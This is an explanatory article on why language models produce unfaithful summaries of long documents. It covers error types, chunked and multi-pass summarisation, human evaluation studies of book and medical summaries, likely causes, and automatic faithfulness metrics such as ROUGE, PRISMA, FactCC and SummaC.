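# Unfaithful summaries of long documents: where language models go wrong and what generating in several passes changes

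## What an unfaithful summary is, and how a model is given a long document

Automatic summarisation is the use of a computer program to shorten a text while keeping its important content. The program is now usually a large language model, which has learned from a very large amount of text to generate text piece by piece. People use these models to summarise news articles, doctors' conversations with patients, company reports and whole novels. The summaries read smoothly, but some add things that are not in the original or distort its content, and a reader who has only the summary cannot tell.

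Unfaithful summaries are a bigger problem with long documents because few people will go back through three hundred pages to check one sentence. For years, a long document also didn't fit into a model's input, so programs split it up, had the model summarise each piece and joined the results. Some multi-pass methods began as a workaround for this limit. Others run the model on the same material several times, in the hope that disagreements between the attempts will reveal errors.

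### Faithful, unfaithful and incomplete

Suppose a town council publishes a 12,000-word report on its roads and bridges. Some way past the middle stand these three (invented) sentences:

> Inspectors closed Harle Bridge on 3 March because they had found cracks in two of its eleven piers. Repairs will take nine months. Until then ambulances must use the ford at Orley, which floods in heavy rain.

Here are four one-sentence summaries of the passage.

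| Kind | Summary |
|---|---|
| Faithful | Harle Bridge closed in March because of cracks in two piers, and ambulances must meanwhile use a ford that floods in heavy rain. |
| Contradiction | Harle Bridge closed in March because of cracks in all eleven piers, and ambulances must meanwhile use a ford that floods in heavy rain. |
| Unsupported addition | Harle Bridge closed in March because a barge had cracked two piers, and ambulances must meanwhile use a ford that floods in heavy rain. |
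| Omission | Harle Bridge closed in March because of cracks in two piers, and repairs will take nine months. |

A summary is faithful if the source supports everything in it. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) states the same condition in terms of logic, requiring the source to entail every statement in the summary. A faithful summary can reword the source or draw inferences from it. For example, it can say "in March" where the source says "on 3 March", because the less exact date follows from the exact one.

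A hallucination is content that the source contradicts or does not contain, such as the eleven cracked piers and the barge. The term came into common use for summaries with *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), which distinguishes two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the document, as the eleven piers do, while an extrinsic one adds material from outside it, like the barge. Many later papers keep these terms but define them slightly differently. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), "intrinsic" means that the output contradicts the source. Maynez and colleagues also count as intrinsic a summary that calls the politician Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London, though they object only that the article does not confirm it.

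Real errors can be very small. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) includes a short chat in which Pam has no time to collect some balloons for a birthday. Robert offers to do it and asks Pam to text him the address of the shop. One model's summary says that Robert agrees to help "by providing the address of the store". The summary gets the people, the balloons and the shop right, but it has Robert giving the address instead of asking for it.

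Because a single sentence can be mostly right, checkers often break summaries into atomic claims, each a statement of one fact that someone can check alone. The contradictory summary of the bridge passage comes apart into five:

- the bridge closed in March
- cracks were the reason
- all eleven piers had cracks
- ambulances must meanwhile use a ford
- the ford floods in heavy rain

If a summary sentence makes five factual claims and the source passage supports four of them, its faithfulness score depends on the unit of counting. Under the instructions for an automatic checker in *Averaging Bias* (2026), a sentence is faithful only if the source supports every factual claim in it, so the whole sentence fails. Counted by claim, the same sentence is 80 percent faithful. Any percentage for faithfulness therefore needs to be given with its unit.

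Omission is a different failing. Everything in the last summary in the table is in the passage, but a hospital manager who relied on it would not learn about the ford. A summary has to leave things out (the faithful one drops the nine months), so an omission is an error only when the missing content is important, and judging that depends on who the summary is for. Omissions are also hard to detect because, as *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) points out, they leave no text to verify, unlike hallucinated claims.

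People often measure the two failings separately. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on AI-written notes of medical consultations, includes the instructions for one faithfulness checker. Under these instructions, information in the transcript but missing from the note is explicitly not an error, so a note could omit a patient's allergy and still pass.

A dropped condition can count as either an omission or an unsupported claim. Suppose the council had promised repairs within nine months *provided the river stays low*, and a summary dropped the condition. *COVERAGE-TRACE* lists lost conditions and qualifications among omissions. But the remaining claim is stronger than what the report says, so a strict checker would mark it as unsupported.

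### Faithful is not the same as true

A summary is faithful if it matches its document, which is a separate question from whether it is true. If the council's report has the date wrong and the inspectors actually closed the bridge on 28 February, a summary with the report's March date is faithful but false. If a barge did hit the bridge and the local newspaper covered it, the barge summary is true but still unfaithful, because the report doesn't mention a barge.

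Maynez and colleagues call this second case a factual hallucination. In one of their examples, a BBC article about the London mayoral election never mentions the year, but a model's one-sentence summary correctly gives it as 2016, as does the summary a journalist wrote.

Researchers disagree about whether a summary may add true information that the document doesn't contain. Maynez and colleagues argue that human summarisers draw on what they know, and that a sports report is better if its writer understands the game. They therefore accept a hallucination when it improves the summary and agrees with background knowledge. The opposing argument is that people often read a summary *instead of* the document. Someone who wants to know what the council admitted about the bridge gets a wrong answer from the barge sentence, even if the sentence is true. Checking a summary for truth also requires sources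 beyond the document, which checking it for faithfulness does not.

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, deal with the disagreement by giving the contested cases a class of their own. Let D be the document, s a sentence of the summary, and E knowledge of the world outside the document (ordinary knowledge of the language doesn't count as outside knowledge). Their main classes are then:

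| Class | Condition | Example from the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | D implies s | Two piers had cracks. |
| Contradicting | D implies that s is false | All eleven piers had cracks. |
| Fabricated | D implies neither s nor its opposite, and D together with E does not imply s | A barge cracked the piers. (No barge did.) |
| Out-Dependent | D alone does not imply s, but D together with E does | A barge cracked the piers. (One did.) |

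Their example of Out-Dependent comes from golf. An article reports that Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and a summary states that he won the Masters Tournament six times. A reader who knows that Masters winners wear a green jacket would call the summary's sentence fully supported, but other readers would have to look it up. Two careful people can therefore give the same sentence opposite labels, and some of the disagreement between studies of faithfulness probably comes from cases like this.

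Outside summarisation, "hallucination" has a broader meaning. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses it both for text that conflicts with facts about the world and for text that is unfaithful to the input. The second sense is the one that matters for summaries.

### Copied sentences and new ones

An extractive summary copies sentences from the source, while an abstractive summary uses new ones. Language models normally write new sentences. This makes their summaries flow, but it also allows errors that copying whole sentences can't introduce, such as turning "two of its eleven piers" into "eleven piers" or adding a barge that the source doesn't mention. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) note in *Extractive is not Faithful* that wrong names and wrong verbs, the most frequent errors of abstractive systems, can never arise inside an extracted sentence.

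They can arise between sentences, though. Take the first and last sentences of the bridge passage and leave out the middle one:

> Inspectors closed Harle Bridge on 3 March because they had found cracks in two of its eleven piers. Until then ambulances must use the ford at Orley, which floods in heavy rain.

Every word comes from the report, but "then" now refers to 3 March, so the ambulances appear to need the ford before the closure rather than after it. A summary can therefore be unfaithful even when all its wording is copied. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in an extracted summary of a news story about Mount Everest. In the article, climbers leave thousands of pounds of rubbish on the mountain, and "that's why" an Indian army team plans to go up and collect it. The summary skipped the sentences about rubbish, so "that's why" followed a remark about how few climbers reach the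 top.

### Tokens and the context window

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. *Understanding and counting tokens*, a help page from OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, puts a token at roughly three-quarters of an English word, so the council's 12,000-word report comes to about 16,000 tokens. This is a rule of thumb, and the ratio varies between models. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, a million tokens hold about 750,000 words on one Claude model but only about 555,000 on another, where the report would take up nearer 22,000 tokens.

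The context window is the maximum number of tokens that a model can handle at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that the instructions, the document and the model's response all count toward this limit, including any reasoning that the model generates before it answers. If the input alone exceeds the limit, Anthropic's system rejects the request with an error message.

The size of the window has changed enormously in three years. When Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *BOOOOKSCORE*, studied the summarising of whole books, GPT-4 had a window of about 8,000 tokens. Half of the council's report would have filled it, with no room left for a summary. By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives that 2026 model a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input may occupy up to 922,000. The report would use about one and a half percent of the window. Claude Fable 5.2 has a window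 of a million tokens, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*

So a document of this length no longer has to be split up to fit into the context window. However, Anthropic warns its customers that accuracy and recall decline as the number of tokens grows.

### Four ways to feed in the report

A call is a request to a model together with the response. The model carries nothing over from one call to the next unless the program making the calls passes it along, so in every method it matters which text the model is given at each step. Suppose the bridge passage begins around word 7,500.

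In a single pass, the program calls the model once. The model receives the instructions and all 12,000 words, including the bridge passage, and generates the summary. The other three methods are forms of multi-pass generation, in which the program calls the model several times and combines the outputs.

Hierarchical merging starts by cutting the document into non-overlapping chunks. With chunks of 4,096 tokens, one of the sizes that Chang and colleagues used, the council's report splits into four chunks of about 3,000 words each. The model summarizes each chunk in a separate call, without access to the rest of the document, to produce four local summaries. The third chunk contains the bridge passage. A fifth call merges the local summaries into one. That call includes none of the report's text, so if the third local summary mentions eleven cracked piers, the model can't check the number.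 A book would have dozens of chunks, and the program would merge their summaries in groups, then merge the merged summaries, until one was left.

Incremental updating goes through the same four chunks in order, keeping one running summary. In the first call, the model summarizes chunk one. In the second, it receives that summary and chunk two, and rewrites the summary to include the new material. The third call contains the bridge passage and a summary of the first two chunks. The fourth call doesn't contain the passage, so the model has only what is left about the bridge in the running summary. If the running summary exceeds a set length, the program makes an extra call for the model to shorten it.

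A sliding window is a stretch of text that moves through the document in steps shorter than itself, so that neighbouring windows overlap. If the window is 3,000 words long and moves 1,000 words at a time, the program makes ten calls to cover the report, one for each position. The windows that start after words 5,000, 6,000 and 7,000 all contain the bridge passage, so the model summarises it three times, each time with different text around it. With chunks, it would summarise the passage only once. The first and last thousand words of the report still get only one attempt. The ten local summaries overlap and may disagree, and the program still has to combine them into one. If two of the three summaries of the bridge passage give two cracked piers and the third gives eleven, the program can compare them.

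## What people find when they check summaries against the source

To count the errors in a summary of a long document, a checker has to know the document. Someone could read the council's report on roads and bridges in about an hour. A novel takes far longer, and most research groups can't afford to pay people to read dozens of novels. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) avoided this expense by hiring people who had already read the books for pleasure.

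### Twenty-six books and five models

Kim and colleagues recruited 14 native English speakers through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and bought electronic copies of 26 books that they had read. Of these books, 25 are fiction and 24 came out in 2023 or early 2024. They average about 121,000 tokens. Recent books were important because a model's training data may include a famous older novel and published summaries of it. The model could then summarise from memory, and the test would be a poor measure of how it handles a text.

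In February 2024, five models summarised every book by hierarchical merging. GPT-4 then split the 130 summaries into 3,158 atomic claims. Each reader checked the claims about a book they knew, with its text at hand, and labelled each claim faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify. They also gave reasons and quoted the book where they could. Readers spent about 11 hours on each book and were paid $200 for it, or $40 per summary. Generating a summary cost a little over $2 on average.

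The percentages below are shares of each model's claims.

| Model | Chunk size (tokens) | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful | Can't verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2 | 16.0 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6 | 12.1 | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5 | 13.1 | 11.3 | 4.1 |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7 | 17.2 | 11.5 | 2.7 |

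Across all five models, the readers accepted 77 percent of the claims, marked 417 as partly supported, and rejected about 250 outright. Counting partly supported claims as accepted raises the acceptance rate to about 98 percent for Claude 3 Opus and 86 percent for Mixtral.

Even when a high percentage of claims are faithful, most summaries contain errors. Claude 3 Opus made about 23 claims per summary, so at a rate of 91 percent, the reader did not fully accept roughly two claims in each. Only four or five of the 130 summaries were faithful throughout (the paper gives both figures). In the breakdown that lists four, none came from Claude 3 Opus, although it had the highest average rate.

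For two of the books, Kim and colleagues hired a second reader, who gave the same label as the first to 91 percent of 115 claims. Two people who accept most claims will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The other 24 books had one reader each, so a gap of a point or two between models means little.

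The models in the table also received the books in different ways, so the scores don't compare the models alone. Kim and colleagues gave Mixtral and GPT-4 chunks of 2,048 tokens to match the set-up in *BOOOOKSCORE*, although both could have handled larger ones. At that size, an average book becomes about 60 local summaries, which the program then merges in pairs. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo often received the entire book at once. Claude's lead of 13 points over GPT-4 could therefore come from a better model, from fewer merges, or from both. Large chunks don't seem to be enough by themselves, since GPT-4 Turbo did no better than GPT-4, but those are also different models. A clean test would run one model on the same books with both chunk sizes.

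Kim and colleagues left two books out of Claude's percentages. For both, Claude declined to merge its local summaries because they didn't seem to belong to the same story. In one case, the second summary covered only a table of contents or similar material. With both books included, 528 of Claude's 594 claims were faithful, or 89 percent.

### What the false claims were about

Kim and colleagues sorted 205 of the unfaithful claims by subject, after setting aside 42 that needed clarification from the readers. Of the 205, 38.6 percent concerned the state of a character or relationship, such as what someone is like or how two people relate to each other, and 31.5 percent concerned events. Another 11.2 percent gave a wrong cause or motive, and 11.2 percent misdescribed the book as a whole, for example by calling a linear story non-linear. The remaining 7.5 percent gave characters thoughts or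 feelings they don't have in the book.

Two of the rejected claims are about *Divine Rivals*, a fantasy novel by Rebecca Ross. Iris Winnow and Roman Kitt compete for the same job at a newspaper, while Iris's brother Forest has gone to fight in a war between two gods.

In Mixtral's summary, Roman "is being pressured by his father to join the family business". The reader rejected this because Roman's father bribes people to get Roman his dream job. The summary is right that Roman comes from a wealthy family, but it reverses the father's influence. Searching the book for "family business" might not settle the question. A checker would need to know about the bribes and infer from them what the father wants.

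GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary describes Forest as "torn between protecting Iris and confronting his past actions". The reader agreed that Forest wants to protect Iris but didn't think he made any real effort to confront his past. So the summary gives an inner conflict to a character with one main motive. Kim and colleagues class this rejection as a subjective judgement, and another careful reader might have accepted the claim.

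Half of the claims (50.2 percent) needed indirect reasoning, meaning that the reader had to combine several pieces of evidence or argue that nothing in the book supported the claim. The reader could refute another 36.8 percent directly. For example, one summary put a party at Victor's house, but the book puts it at Helen's. Another 7.2 percent were subjective, and the last 5.7 percent depended on information from outside the book. For example, one summary called the novel *Wildfire* the first in its series. It is the second, but a reader can't tell that from the book alone.

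Spot checks are therefore an unreliable way to verify a summary, because looking up one passage will reveal the error about the house but not the one about the father. The automatic raters that Kim and colleagues tried also missed many of the false claims.

### What the summaries left out

Kim and colleagues also asked each reader for a general comment on every summary, including any major omissions. Readers complained of omissions in 52 percent of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus, 65 percent for both GPT-4 and Mixtral, 81 percent for GPT-4 Turbo and 85 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Missing events were the most common complaint for nearly every model. One summary of *Divine Rivals* left out that Roman is Carver, the stranger with whom Iris exchanges letters. That omission loses much of the plot, though every sentence in the summary could still be faithful.

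GPT-4 Turbo processed books in far larger chunks than GPT-4 but still drew more complaints about omissions, so access to more of the book at once didn't guarantee a fuller summary. Readers also found that at least a fifth of Claude 3 Opus's summaries focused too much on the book's ending, compared with 7.7 percent of GPT-4 Turbo's, so a passage's position may affect how a model summarizes it.

Some summaries also wrongly included text from outside the story, such as the acknowledgements and author biographies in the electronic books. This happened in 19 to 35 percent of the summaries from each model except Claude 3 Opus. Mixtral's summary of *Divine Rivals* ends with the author thanking her literary agent, her editors and her cover designer.

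All of these models are now old, so we can't use the percentages from early 2024 to estimate how often a model from late 2026 summarizes a novel incorrectly. The kinds of error will probably persist longer, because they depend on what stories are like and how hard their implications are to check.

### Scientific conclusions that become too broad

A summary of a research article can get every name and number right and still mislead by presenting a limited finding as a general one. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) set out to measure this kind of error in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*.

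One of their examples is a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. According to the original text, a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. The participants were young people with type 2 diabetes, some of whom were also taking metformin or insulin. In the summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B, dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option" for youths with the disease. The summary omits the dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and it adds the word "safe", which does not appear in the conclusion Peters and Chin-Yee quote.

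Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three signs of a broad conclusion:

- a generic statement, which is about a whole category of people or things and gives no quantity ("parental warmth is protective")
- a result in the present tense, where the past tense would limit it to the people in the study
- a recommendation to do something, where the source only describes a result

They then compared each summary with its source and counted an overgeneralisation if the summary had at least one of these signs and the source had none. They tested four older models on 200 abstracts, half of them medical, and six newer models on the medical half only. Some of the models also summarised 100 full medical articles, bringing the total to 4,900 summaries. They tried three requests: one simply asked for a summary, another told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and a third told it not to introduce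 any inaccuracies.

The next table shows the number of overgeneralised summaries per 100 medical abstracts for the six newer models, which Peters and Chin-Yee tested in March 2025. Twenty of the abstracts already had a broad conclusion, so the count cannot exceed 80.

| Model | Plain request | Step by step | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 57 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 58 | 61 |
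| DeepSeek | 29 | 51 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 26 | 8 |

The opposite change, from a broad conclusion to a narrow one, never exceeded seven per hundred. There were fewer broad conclusions to narrow, but that does not explain the whole difference. LLaMA 3.3 broadened 71 of the 80 narrow conclusions and narrowed only two of the 20 broad ones.

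Asking for accuracy increased the number of broad conclusions in summaries from three of the four newer models that received the request. DeepSeek's count more than doubled, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 14 to 8. Across all the models, the odds of a broad conclusion were 1.9 times as high with the accuracy request as with the plain one, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 3.3.

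People also exaggerate when they summarise research. Peters and Chin-Yee compared language models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. However, these experts were writing for other experts, and a university press office might have exaggerated more.

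Some of these overgeneralisations are clearly harmful, such as the dulaglutide summary, which could mislead a doctor. Others are mild. One abstract reports that drinking coffee *did not result* in significantly more of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat, and a model's summary reports that coffee *does not* significantly increase them. A result about the people in one trial doesn't entail a claim about coffee drinkers in general, but plenty of readers would accept the rewording. For the four older models, the number of overgeneralised summaries in every condition is identical to the number that moved from the past tense to the present, so their headline rates are in effect counts of tense changes. Peters and Chin-Yee compared each summary with the source's own wording and did not try to judge whether the evidence justified the broader claim. That standard fits the definition of faithfulness,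 but it makes the figures a poor estimate of how often a reader would come away with a false belief.

Whether a generic statement misleads also depends on who reads it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) point out that scientists often use generics themselves, as in "statins reduce cardiovascular events", and that the risk of overgeneralising grows when different audiences interpret them differently.

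Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising science because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts, which is a little generous as a reading of the results. When given a plain request to summarise the 100 medical abstracts, Claude 2 produced one fewer broad conclusion than the abstracts contained, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11 more, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 20 more. The result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.064) and looks more like a weaker version of the same tendency to overgeneralise than an absence of it.

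### Summaries of patient records

Hospital records are long and repetitive, and mistakes in summarising them can harm patients. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a preprint in which Bodanki and colleagues examined 706 summaries from a group of seven hospitals. A tool inside Epic, an electronic health record system, generated the summaries from patients' notes.

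On average, the tool used only 5.8 percent of a patient's available notes, which Yesil Science calls cherry-picking. That percentage doesn't measure how much information was lost, because many notes repeat earlier ones and a few well-chosen notes could cover most of what a doctor needs. But the tool can't report a fact that appears only in the notes it didn't use.

Bodanki and colleagues relied mostly on an automatic detector they built rather than on human checkers. It split 671 summaries into 40,452 small units of content and flagged 11.79 percent of these as hallucinations, or about seven units in a summary of 60. They had compared the detector with doctors' judgements on only five summaries, where the two agreed on 97 percent of 295 units. If the detector errs at that rate everywhere, the true share could be anywhere from about 9 to 15 percent, but five summaries are little evidence that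 it does.

They also looked at 385 pairs of summaries, each pair produced by the tool from the same record. The two summaries had the same meaning in only 38 percent of pairs, so what a doctor learns from the tool depends partly on chance. This figure doesn't measure hallucination, because two summaries can select different facts and both be faithful.

Other medical studies report very different error rates. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) reports hallucinations in 42 percent of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits in San Francisco, and omissions of relevant information in 47 percent. Only a third of the summaries had no errors, though most errors had little potential for harm. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), clinicians checked 12,999 sentences. They found hallucinations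 in only 1.47 percent but judged 44 percent of those serious enough to affect a patient's care, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*.

The 42 percent rate counts summaries and the 1.47 percent rate counts sentences, so the two are closer than they look. If each sentence independently had a 1.47 percent chance of containing a hallucination, the chance that a summary of *n* sentences contained at least one would be 1 − 0.9853ⁿ. For 30 sentences, that is 36 percent. The difference in units could therefore account for most of the gap, but the two studies also used different models and different kinds of medical text, so the closeness of 36 percent to 42 percent may be a coincidence.

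Reports from everyday use tend to be more favourable. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes the summaries in a pilot as safe, with rare errors. According to epocrates, a medical news and reference service, the pilot ran for ten weeks on one ward with 11 senior doctors, who received drafts by email overnight and could use, edit or ignore them. A doctor with patients waiting will notice fewer errors than the readers in *FABLES*, who had hours to go through a list of claims one by one.

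*How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports on a trial with 100 hospital admissions in New York. Junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI drafts than of summaries written by physicians, yet the senior doctors who reviewed the notes afterwards flagged more inaccuracies in those that had started as AI drafts. The junior doctors had apparently left errors in, so low error counts from busy users may partly reflect how little they checked.

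Some complaints about summaries come from the length of the source. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, clinicians rated 208 AI summaries of patients' charts and marked 75 as negative. Their complaints included erroneous information, missing information, and omissions that occurred because a record exceeded the tool's token limit.

### Causes that act at any length

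Most of the errors above could just as easily occur in a summary of a one-page document. The confusion about who should provide the balloon shop's address arose in a summary of a chat of eight messages. Huang and colleagues, who published the example, had four small models summarise thousands of such chats and used GPT-4o to mark the unfaithful passages. Even on these short texts, Llama 3.1 8B, which has eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), was unfaithful in 30 percent of its summaries, and Llama 3.2 1B, which has one billion, in 83 percent.

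One likely cause is that models fill gaps with what they learned in training. The model that added the correct year to the BBC's story about the London mayoral election must have done this, since the year wasn't in the article. *FABLES* reports a more extreme case, in which GPT-4 Turbo summarized a fantasy romance whose main characters are called Lilith and Vale. The summary includes an Instagram influencer, a TikTok creator, a political activist on Twitter and someone who uses Facebook for business, none of whom are in the book. Kim and colleagues trace these characters to a brief mention of the author's social media accounts, which the model apparently turned into a subplot.

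Most of the books in *FABLES* were probably too new for the models' training data to include plot summaries of them, so the models probably filled any gaps with patterns common in fiction. Mixtral added a rich father who pushes his son into the family business to *Divine Rivals*, perhaps because such fathers are familiar figures in fiction. This is a guess, and the model could also have misread a passage or garbled it while merging summaries. Kim and colleagues classified errors by subject and by the reasoning needed to refute them, neither of which identifies a cause. A direct test would alter a document so that it conflicts with what is typical of such documents, then check which version appears in the summary.

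Models also make mistakes by drawing conclusions. In a pilot study reported by Clinical Trials Arena, GPT-4o and Llama 3 each summarised 50 detailed medical notes. The researchers observed that Llama 3 tended to report details as they stood, whereas GPT-4o made "bold, two-step reasoning statements" that could lead to hallucinations. This seems plausible, but the counts barely support it, since 21 of GPT-4o's summaries contained incorrect information, compared with 19 of Llama 3's.

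There is better evidence that models learn unfaithfulness from their training summaries. This was a central concern in 2020, when developers usually trained summarisers on articles paired with human-written summaries. In the mayoral election example, the journalist's own summary also added the year. Training on many such pairs rewards a model for producing details that aren't in the article, so it learns to add details but can't learn which additions are true.

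Researchers have tested this by changing the training. According to Huang and colleagues, Goyal and Durrett (2021) identified the words in training summaries that stated unsupported facts and kept the model from learning from them, which made its summaries more faithful. Goyal and others found in 2022 that longer training on flawed summaries contributed to factual errors, and that giving less weight to the words the model predicted least well substantially reduced those errors.

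Huang and colleagues took the idea further and trained models *against* unfaithful words. Their most effective method was unlikelihood training. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives to a word or piece of a word x, and let ε be a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the bad examples count. Training then tries to minimise two quantities:

- for each x in a faithful summary: −(1 − ε) log p(x)
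- for each x in a passage marked as unfaithful: −ε log(1 − p(x))

The first is small when the model gives the faithful wording a high probability, and the second is small when it gives the unfaithful wording a low one. If the model gives a marked word a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 2.3ε, but at a probability of 0.1 it falls to about 0.1ε. The penalty applies only to the marked words, not to the correct parts of a bad summary. After this training, a model's summary of the balloon chat correctly has Robert asking for the address.

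The method scored higher on automatic measures of faithfulness than training on faithful summaries alone. This result shows that training can reduce these errors, but not that training caused them. Goyal and Durrett's experiments come closer to showing a cause because they removed the suspected source of the errors.

It is less clear how much this explains about today's chatbots, whose developers also train them on people's ratings of their answers. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that raters may prefer confident, widely applicable answers to cautious ones, and that models learn to overgeneralise as a result. They mention as possible support that ChatGPT-4.5 was still a research preview and overgeneralised less than most of the other new models. One model is weak evidence, and both Claude models in the same comparison were finished products with lower counts. Peters and Chin-Yee also suggest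 that models learn to overgeneralise from articles in which scientists do so themselves. They compare the accuracy request that backfired to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, which makes them think of one, but say that this explanation remains to be tested. Their experiment showed that the request changed the results for the models they used, but it did not establish the reason.

Finally, summaries have to be short, and qualifiers are easy to cut. The dulaglutide summary is shorter than the original conclusion because it omits the dose, the comparison and the duration. Compression must account for some of the lost qualifiers, but it can't be the whole explanation. Changing "did not" to "does not" saves no space, and the experts at *NEJM Journal Watch*, who also had to shorten the articles, mostly kept the conclusions no broader than the originals.

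The randomness of the output also matters. At higher values of a setting called temperature, models produce less likely words more often. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76 percent lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. The request to summarise was the same at both settings, so a good part of the overgeneralising seems to depend on how the model selects words.

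## How well automatic checkers detect errors in long summaries

Checking one book summary by hand cost Kim and colleagues $40 and took a reader about two hours. An experiment that compares several ways of summarising may need hundreds of these checks, so most researchers use a program to score the summaries instead. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) calls these programs reference-based metrics if they compare a summary with one written by a person, and input-based metrics if they compare it with the source document.

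### Comparing a summary with a reference

ROUGE, a family of scores from 2004, measures how much of its wording a summary shares with the reference. The simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts single words:

- precision P = shared words ÷ words in the summary
- recall R = shared words ÷ words in the reference
- ROUGE-1 F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Suppose the reference summary for the passage about Harle Bridge is "Cracks in two piers closed Harle Bridge". The false summary "Cracks in eleven piers closed Harle Bridge" shares six of its seven words with the reference, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.86. A faithful summary, "The bridge shut after inspectors found damage to two supports", shares only "bridge" and "two" out of its ten words, so its precision is 0.20, its recall 0.29 and its F1 0.24. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* reports that Falke and colleagues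 found in 2019 that ROUGE, which measures this kind of word overlap, did not correlate with factual correctness.

BERTScore depends less on exact wording. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, and the program matches each word with the most similar one in the other text. "Shut" can then match "closed", but "eleven" is probably also quite similar to "two", so a wrong number may lower the score only slightly.

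PRISMA compares facts instead of words. In *A Modular Approach for Multimodal Summarization of TV Shows* (2024), which introduced it, GPT-4 Turbo splits both summaries into atomic claims. Fact precision (FP) is the share of the summary's claims that the reference supports, and fact recall (FR) is the share of the reference's claims that the summary supports. PRISMA combines them in the same way as F1:

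PRISMA = 2 ÷ (1/FP + 1/FR)

The same paper compares the two scores on television episodes that several people had summarised. When one person's summary served as the reference for another's, the human summaries scored 42.6 on ROUGE-1, below the best automatic system's 44.9. On PRISMA, the human summaries scored 79.9 and the best system 45.2, a much more plausible result.

PRISMA still doesn't measure faithfulness. If the reference summary leaves out the ford, a correct sentence about the ford lowers the score. The metric's designers did this deliberately because they assumed that facts missing from the reference were unimportant. A low score can therefore come from an unusual selection of facts as well as from false ones.

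### Comparing a summary with its source

Most input-based metrics use a small model to estimate whether the source entails a sentence of the summary. They differ mainly in how they divide a long source and how they combine the results.

*Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* introduced FactCC, a checker that doesn't divide the source. Its developers trained it on altered sentences from news articles. They made false sentences by swapping names, numbers or pronouns, or by adding or removing a "not", and made accurate paraphrases by translating sentences into another language and back. The model learned to tell the two apart, with the article as input.

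FactCC reached a balanced accuracy of 74 percent on sentences from real summaries, while models trained on ordinary entailment data scored only about 52 percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faithful sentences that a checker accepts and the share of unfaithful sentences that it flags. A checker that accepts every sentence scores 50 percent, the same as guessing.

FactCC uses BERT, which can take only 512 tokens at once. The council's report has about 16,000 tokens, so the input would end long before the bridge passage.

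Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, found another problem with checking a whole document at once. An entailment model gave a probability of 0.91 that an article entailed a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the article supported the third sentence. They got better results by pairing every sentence of the source with every sentence of the summary. These are the entailment scores for that article:

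| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest score | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simpler version of the metric, SummaC-ZS, keeps the highest score in each column and averages them, which gives 0.67 here. If E(i, j) is the score for source sentence i and summary sentence j, and the summary has N sentences, the formula is:

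score = (1/N) × Σⱼ maxᵢ E(i, j)

A single stray high score can distort the result of SummaC-ZS, and a long source makes one more likely. SummaC-Conv therefore uses a small trained component that takes into account all the scores for each summary sentence, not just the highest. It reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4 percent on six collections of news summaries.

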